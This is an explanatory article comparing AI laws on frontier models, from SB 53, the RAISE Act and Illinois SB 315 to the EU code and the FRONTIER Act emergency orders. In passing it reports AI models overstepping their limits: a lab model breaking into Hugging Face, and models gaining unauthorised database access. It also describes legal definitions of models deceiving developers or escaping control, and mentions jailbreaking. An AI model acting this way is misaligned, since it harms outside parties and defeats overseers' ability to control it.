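# Laws on dangerous AI releases, autonomous weapons and AI-generated media: what each would and would not prevent

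## What can a law about AI forbid, and what can it only bring into the open?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) govern how AI systems are built, sold and used. Many deal with familiar problems such as privacy or discrimination in hiring. Three newer groups of laws cover AI models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and text, images, audio and video produced by AI. In each group, lawmakers can ban something outright, allow it but require that someone be told about it, or choose one of several options in between. Their choice largely determines which harms a law can prevent and which it can only record.

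### Models, weapons and media

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training. California's statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer.

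A developer can release a model in two ways. The first is to keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The developer can then refuse a request, close an abuser's account, quickly tighten the safeguards or take the model offline. The second is to publish the weights, which lets users download this *open-weight model*, customize it and run it on their own systems, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes. The developer cannot recall the copies, and someone with a copy can train the safeguards out.

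Some developers host a model themselves before publishing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI first offered its Kimi K3 on its own servers, with the weights to follow, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that hosting companies such as Databricks were then expected to offer the model too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's governor commissioned, lists benefits of publishing weights for innovation, competition, privacy and science, and notes that outside researchers can inspect an open model more deeply. It also warns that open models may be easier for malicious people to misuse.

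A company may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. California's definition of deployment requires a third party who receives the model, so it does not cover this *internal use*, and the legislature had to write separate provisions for it.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that flies to an area, searches for vehicles and strikes the ones it classifies as enemy tanks. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire is not autonomous in this sense, no matter how much software it carries. Governments dispute exactly where the boundary is.

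AI-generated media means text, images, audio and video that a model has made or altered. Most of it deceives nobody, but a *deepfake* is the kind that falsely appears to show a real person, place or event. Disclosure rules may require a label that people can see, or a hidden signal or signed record that software can read.

### Seven legal tools

The table ranks the main tools roughly by how far each one interferes before anything has gone wrong.

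| Tool | What it does | Example from outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Forbids an act or a product, whether or not anyone is told about it | A cap on lead in children's products |
| Licensing | Forbids an act until an authority approves it | A company may not sell a new drug before the regulator approves it |
| Power to block one product | Leaves products on sale unless an agency or court stops a particular one | A food-safety agency orders a contaminated batch off the shelves |
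| Duty of care | Requires reasonable precautions without listing them | Motorists must drive with reasonable care |
| Outside audit | Requires an independent examiner to check a company's account of itself | Accountants examine the books of listed companies |
| Disclosure rule | Allows an act on condition that someone informs the public, a user or an authority | Packaged food carries a list of ingredients |
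| Liability after harm | Makes whoever is responsible for an injury pay for it | A manufacturer compensates a person whom a defective product injured |

The ranking can mislead, because a small fine for breaking a prohibition may worry a company less than the prospect of a ruinous lawsuit. Licensing and a power to block can lead to the same decision about the same model, but they differ in what happens when officials do nothing. If the agency is slow or understaffed, licensing keeps even harmless products off the market, while a power to block leaves even dangerous ones on it. People who fear lost innovation and people who fear catastrophe therefore have good reason to fight over which one a law uses, even though the choice looks procedural.

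A duty of care can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee. However, a company may not learn what counted as reasonable until a court rules on it, perhaps years later.

Disclosure prevents harm only if other people act on it, such as a customer who buys elsewhere, a journalist who investigates or a legislator who writes a stricter law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats transparency as a means to accountability but says it is often insufficient without a way to verify what companies publish. It cites critics who speak of "transparency washing", in which companies publish information instead of changing what they do. Even if disclosures are audited, a developer can disclose only what it knows, and the report expresses doubt that developers alone can understand the risks of such a new technology.

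Incident reports, in which companies tell an authority what has gone wrong, continue disclosure after release. Pilots and airlines have long reported this way, and the US space agency NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the aviation regulator. But the California report cites evidence of low compliance even where the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

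Lawmakers have turned to disclosure first for frontier models partly because it lets them act while still gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is also easier to defend in American courts, although the constitutional protection of free speech limits what the state can compel a company to publish. By the California report's reading of precedent, a court is more likely to uphold a requirement to publish plain, uncontroversial facts than one to publish subjective judgements.

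Actual laws combine prohibitions with disclosure requirements. California lets a company largely decide what its safety plan says, but requires the company to publish the plan and then follow it, which turns the disclosure into something closer to a duty.

### Why the line falls at computing power or revenue

A law about catastrophic risk that applied to every AI model would burden many developers whose products could not injure people on a large scale. A law can exempt those developers by setting a threshold, which is a fixed number for something measurable. Thresholds are common in other fields. The California report notes that US banks with at least $250 billion in assets get closer supervision, and that chemical plants need a federal permit if they could emit 100 tons of a regulated air pollutant a year. The 100-ton cutoff does not mark a sudden change from safe to deadly emissions. LawAI,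 a legal think tank, observes that most characteristics used for thresholds vary continuously, and that governments draw lines through them anyway.

Training compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it when budgeting, before training begins, and so know which rules will apply. Test results are available only after training, and the number of users only after release. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models.

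Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also argues that without a first filter, every developer would have to pay for long tests of dangerous capabilities, which only the largest companies could afford. The article proposes that officials use compute to choose which models need testing, and impose restrictions only on the basis of the test results. An over-broad threshold would then do limited damage, because the maker of a harmless model would pay for an evaluation and carry on. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if it triggered a prohibition.

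A revenue threshold, by contrast, spares small companies that lack the staff to comply. California sets its threshold at $500 million in the preceding year, and most of the law's duties apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

The compute thresholds are weakly justified. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had reached 10^26 when the Biden administration first used that figure in a 2023 executive order. Three US states have since adopted it. The European Union chose 10^25, and lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

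A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The first model recorded by the research group Epoch AI as exceeding 10^26 operations in training was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models over 10^26 and 165 over 10^25 by the end of 2028. Maldonado likens this growth to a tax on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk.

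Whether it is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to watch the newest models for new abilities should rise with the frontier. One meant to catch every model above some level of danger should stay fixed, or fall as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, allows for this second case, accepting that a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society does not adapt fast enough to what the models can do.

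Thresholds also miss some capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding while almost certainly staying under 10^26 training operations. Models of this type improve with more computing time per question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Developers can also get much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost through *distillation*, which means training a small model on the larger one's outputs. In October 2025 the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below California's threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that US government tests had nonetheless found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and to *jailbreaking*, the use of crafted requests to get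 past safeguards.

California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The gap can be small. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities.

It is also unclear which computation should count toward a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation that generated artificial training data, or count part of the training twice if the run crashed and had to restart. A company close to the threshold has good reason to choose the lower count, and outsiders can seldom check it. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not rule out. Its estimate for Anthropic's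 Claude Opus 4 ran from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, with the American threshold in the middle of that range.

The alternatives also have problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research. The California report cautions against company-level thresholds because small firms can build influential models and because large firms in other industries may only be experimenting with AI. Using AI spending as the trigger largely addresses the second concern but not the first. Maldonado prefers a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal centre would keep up to date. That definition comes closest to what the laws are meant to address, but it requires tests that people trust, and nobody can run them until the model exists.

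### Four questions for judging a rule

These questions apply equally to a model, a weapon or a video:

1. Whom does the rule cover? Thresholds matter here, and so do borders. American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's open-weight release, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) pointed out.
2. What act triggers it? The trigger might be training, internal use, release, sale, firing a weapon or posting a video. Whatever happens earlier is outside the rule.
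3. Who would notice a breach? It may be an inspector, a rival, an employee, a victim or nobody.
4. What can still be undone by then? A broadcaster can add a missing label to a video. No court can reverse an air strike.

An imaginary law requires any company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish the results of its danger tests before it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. One such company learns from its tests that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. The company leaves that result out, publishes the rest and releases the model.

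The law covers this company but would not cover a start-up with $40 million in revenue and an equally capable model. Its requirements take effect when a model is released, so the company could have used the model internally for six months beforehand, and secured the weights poorly, without breaking any rule.

Detecting the breach is harder. The employees who ran the tests know about it, but outsiders who tested the released model could show only that it is dangerous, not that the company knew. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar complaint about California's actual law, arguing that without a systematic check on compliance, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An audit requirement would at least make someone responsible for checking.

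Suppose an employee reports a danger three months after a model's release. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can withdraw it the same day, though it cannot take back the answers the model has already given. If the company published the weights, the state can fine it, but the fine does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

If licensing replaced the disclosure rule at the same thresholds, the law would still not cover the start-up or the internal use. But anyone could see that a release without a licence broke the law, and the licensing authority could refuse a licence while the company still held the only copy of the model. The concealed test result would remain a problem, because an authority that relied on the applicant's own tests would probably approve the model.

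## What do laws that make developers publish safety plans prevent?

California's law covers more than the imaginary one. A company that used a dangerous model internally for six months would have to send the state a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment it made of that use. It would also have had to publish how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Leaving the pathogen result out of its release report would probably break the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law would not stop the company from releasing the model if it published the result honestly and its own safety plan allowed the release.

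### Three states, nearly one text

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The year before, he had vetoed a stricter bill and convened experts to propose a different approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The law's start date is 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

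New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes. Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely resembles California's law, and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

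Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The figures below come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
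|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, with an exemption for academic research at New York universities | Same as California |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
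| What the company publishes | A safety plan, reviewed yearly; any material change within 30 days, with reasons; a report on each new model at or before release | Same | Same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Internal use | The plan must cover it; the state receives summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | Same |
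| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |

New York's original act set the casualty figure at 100 people, and some summaries, including the one by Levi and colleagues, still give that number.

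The laws also apply to companies based outside the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets them as covering any developer whose models people there can use, which would include practically every major developer in the world.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories. Developers below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report on each frontier model and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

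New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a statement of its identity, owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles licensing, except that officials do not assess the model. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes.

### Which dangers count

All three laws define catastrophic risk by cause as well as by size. The harm must come from a model that does one of the following:

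- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording about oversight leaves a large gap. If a criminal gang directs a model through an attack that shuts down a chain of hospitals, the definition arguably excludes the attack, however many people die, because humans are supervising it. The definition also excludes damage that builds up over thousands of small frauds, because the deaths or losses must come from a single incident.

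The duty to report a "critical safety incident" is narrower still. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights, the company would not have to report it under this heading until someone was hurt as a result. An incident can count without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

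### What an Illinois auditor checks

The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Under the act, an audit would run roughly as follows:

1. The company hires an auditor with access to technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
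2. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read the documents on its premises.
3. The auditor checks whether the safety plan covers ten required topics, among them danger thresholds, the security of weights and internal use. The auditor then compares the plan with what the company did. If the plan promises a biological-weapons test before every release, for example, the auditor would look for evidence that staff ran it.
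4. The auditor also checks that the company reviewed its plan, published material changes, issued the required model reports and sent the state its internal-use summaries.
5. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make others follow the plan.
6. A signed report describes any material departures from the requirements and recommends improvements. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

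The act limits the audit to the section on safety plans and related publications, so the audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection. Cooley, a law firm, describes it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the whole act.

The act requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, but does not set a minimum level of safety. A company could decide that a model is dangerous only once it can guide a complete novice through every step of making a pathogen, and accept anything less. An auditor who thought that reckless would still have to find that the company had complied, and the auditor's recommendations also concern compliance with the act. New York requires slightly more, a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" each topic, and its regulator may add reporting requirements, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk either.

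A company can also weaken its plan. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the statutes do not require it to wait before relying on the change. On a plain reading, a company could loosen a threshold on Monday, release a model under the looser threshold on Tuesday and publish the new plan three weeks later. The report on the model would still be due on Tuesday, so attentive readers might notice that it doesn't match the old plan.

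Audits can still catch a company that promises a test and skips it. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, so a bad report could have consequences well beyond the statutory fine. That risk also gives a company's lawyers good reason to promise as little as possible in the plan.

### How the European Union's duties differ

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce *systemic risk*, meaning the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Developers of such models must also report serious incidents, keep the models adequately secure, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission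 has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that spells out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company that signs the code defines tiers of risk in advance, states which tiers it would find unacceptable, and commits not to proceed with a model whose risks fall in those tiers. Before release, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the model safe enough. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, but the code allows exceptions, such as when the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

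The code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day deadline covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been injured.

Companies still choose their own risk tiers, so a European plan can also be weak. But the Commission can ask whether the plan meets the legal duty to mitigate risk, and it can ultimately restrict or withdraw the model. The European public may learn less than Californians do, though, because the fullest documents go to the regulator and the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly finds that a broad consensus is taking shape across jurisdictions, although governments disagree about definitions and scope.

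### California's first year

Outsiders can read the published plans and model reports, but they cannot easily judge whether developers comply with the rest of SB 53. Incident reports, summaries of risk from developers' internal use of their models, and whistleblowers' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027, so it has published no official count of either in the law's first year.

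The best-known alleged breach dates from February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own safety plan required. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at hacking. The company replied that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied. A state would find it difficult to prove in court what a company had meant by its own plan. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so the Midas Project could not sue under the law.

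The reporting rules may miss incidents like one in July 2026, in which a model running inside an AI laboratory broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's account came out five days before the developer's, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute. Under California's definition, a break-in that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage would be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

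Ziosi and colleagues, whose report the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026, see the same weakness. They write that hypothetical risks became documented ones over the year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, to strengthen model evaluations, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They nonetheless call SB 53 a critical first step. Their assessment is a friendly one, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group that proposed the approach. The report is mainly a guide to implementing the law, and many of the choices it discusses remain open, including how detailed safety plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

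Employees may notice problems that officials and watchdogs can't see. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar rules, but New York's amended act has none.

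### Is publication enough?

Supporters argue that a statute with fixed tests would soon be out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls unprecedented. A company can add a new hacking test to its plan within days, while a legislature might need a year to add one to a statute. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that yearly plan reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports together create a continuous feedback loop.

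These laws should at least prevent some developers from dropping safety promises quietly. The leading developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, as California's legislature acknowledged in the statute, but a company under pressure from rivals could have abandoned a promise without telling anyone. Now it must either keep the promise or publish the change and defend it.

Critics reply that the laws leave outsiders very little time to act on the information. A company is allowed to wait until release to publish its risk results. If the model has open weights, anyone alarmed by the results is too late, because copies can't be recalled. None of the three laws lets officials halt a release because a model is dangerous.

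The binding sections of California's law do not require developers to take due care, although the legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on their doing so. A developer that truthfully publishes a careless plan and then follows it has complied. Brookings therefore goes too far in describing the catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The evidence that safety-plan laws generate may well lead to better laws, as Ziosi and colleagues hope, but the later laws would then be the ones preventing harm.

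### Will Congress override the states?

A federal law can displace state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call *preemption*. The sponsors of the main federal proposal want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kevin Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that any change one state forces on the training of frontier models affects users everywhere, because a laboratory cannot afford a separate training run for every state. A farmer, by contrast, can build separate pens to meet California's rules for pigs.

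The argument would be strong against a state law that dictated how to train a model. It is weaker against SB 53 and its copies because they mostly require documents, and nearly the same documents in each state. All three states also let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead, once officials designate one. Illinois requires the federal regime to include comparable audits as well.

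Governor Pritzker made the opposing case when he signed the Illinois bill. He said Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois.

Congress's most ambitious attempt began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework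 for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it displaced so much state law.

On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes its preemption of state laws as narrower, covering only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. The bill is stronger in some respects than the laws it would replace. Developers would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to weights or loss of control, even if no one was hurt. Companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

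But the bill omits the draft's whistleblower protections, and its ban on state requirements would remain even if a court struck down the federal duties. If a company persuaded a judge that the publication requirements violate free speech, Americans could end up with neither set of rules. The Canary Institute's analysis suggests that adding one sentence would fix this.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Congress had not enacted the FRONTIER Act by early December, so the state laws still stand. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

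## What would a law against dangerous releases say?

The California and New York legislatures both passed outright bans on dangerous releases before Congress began drafting its own rules. Both bans relied on the phrase "unreasonable risk", and neither survived.

### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. A developer could not release such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban also covered most internal use.

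Developers did not need official approval for a release. They judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could sue a developer that judged it wrongly. Late amendments limited the main fine to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. That fine could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In the veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever people used them for, and could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller, specialised ones. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 threshold but leaves out the release ban, so these objections can't be the whole explanation.

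New York's original RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

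Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that the amendments demanded by Governor Hochul removed both the release ban and the distillation clause, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York and California fit a wider pattern found by CSIS, in which the most pro-regulatory state bills have made little progress while modest ones that match what companies already do have become law.

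Hochul's complaint that the act was too vague had some merit. A developer reading either ban could not tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe was allowed. But American courts have long applied the word "unreasonable" in negligence cases. Roughly, a risk is unreasonable if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A judge would know how to approach the question, but might not know where to find estimates of the precaution's cost and the expected harm.

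### The federal drafts of 2026

The main federal proposals would let the government block a particular model, rather than rely on each developer to apply a ban to itself. The table draws on Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

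| | Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The government judges a model unsafe; negotiators had not settled the extent of the power | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | An imminent risk above the same numbers, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control |
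| Who decides | The federal government | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Burden of proof | Not settled for blocking; a company might have to prove, on request, that it takes reasonable steps | At a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order | Commerce, as the party asking for the order, would presumably have to prove its case |
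| Appeal | Federal court | A hearing at Commerce, then federal court in Washington | The case starts in court; appeals from that court normally go to the D.C. Circuit |
| Status | Talks had stalled by 29 September | In House committees since July | Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating the draft |

The Senate negotiators were John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would combine a duty of care with the power to block. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, adds that the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable steps. A company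 that had never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons would have no test results to provide. Officials could learn this before anyone was hurt, whereas courts usually examine a duty of care only after an injury.

On 10 September the senators seemed close to a deal. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether a bill could appear before the November election. One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold, but this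 account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it on 29 September. Early access would fix a weakness of the state laws, which let a company publish its risk results on the day of release. But 45 days of access helps only if the tests are finished in time and someone has the power to act on the results. Without that power, a board that found something alarming could only try to persuade the company to wait.

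### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these proposals. An emergency order under it would go through these steps:

1. A warning reaches the Commerce Department. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, an outside body that assesses their safety practices. If this verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
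2. The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery. It may suspend the whole model, or only a particular use or group of customers. It lapses after 45 days at most.
4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
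5. If the danger remains, the Secretary can issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a fresh finding.
6. The developer can challenge the final order in court. The judge may overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Filing a lawsuit does not suspend the order.

A company that disobeys would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

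The deadlines restrain the government as well as the developer. If a company requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't then issue another provisional order on the same facts, so a slow department could lose control of a dangerous model.

The burden of proof looks fairly light. The bill's definitions do not include "adequate evidence", but in federal contracting rules the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief. The hearing also takes place inside the Commerce Department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses.

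Unlike the state definitions, the bill also covers some cyberattacks that humans direct. It counts help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon as a source of catastrophic risk if that help is not publicly available.

The verifiers assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary can suspend a model under the emergency section only if it poses an *imminent* risk, so a model can fail the verifiers' test without being subject to emergency suspension.

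Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI, partly because verifiers can update their methods without waiting for Congress. King also finds two flaws. First, the verifier requirement covers only companies that exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a company that spent well over $10 billion before earning any revenue would be exempt. Second, officials may raise the 10^26 compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

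After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

Anthropic's draft would use a similar warning system but give the Secretary's role to a judge. Evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically examine laboratories and their models, and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Commerce could then ask the judge to suspend the model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state laws on frontier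 AI.

### An illustration: a 1% chance of a $20 billion attack

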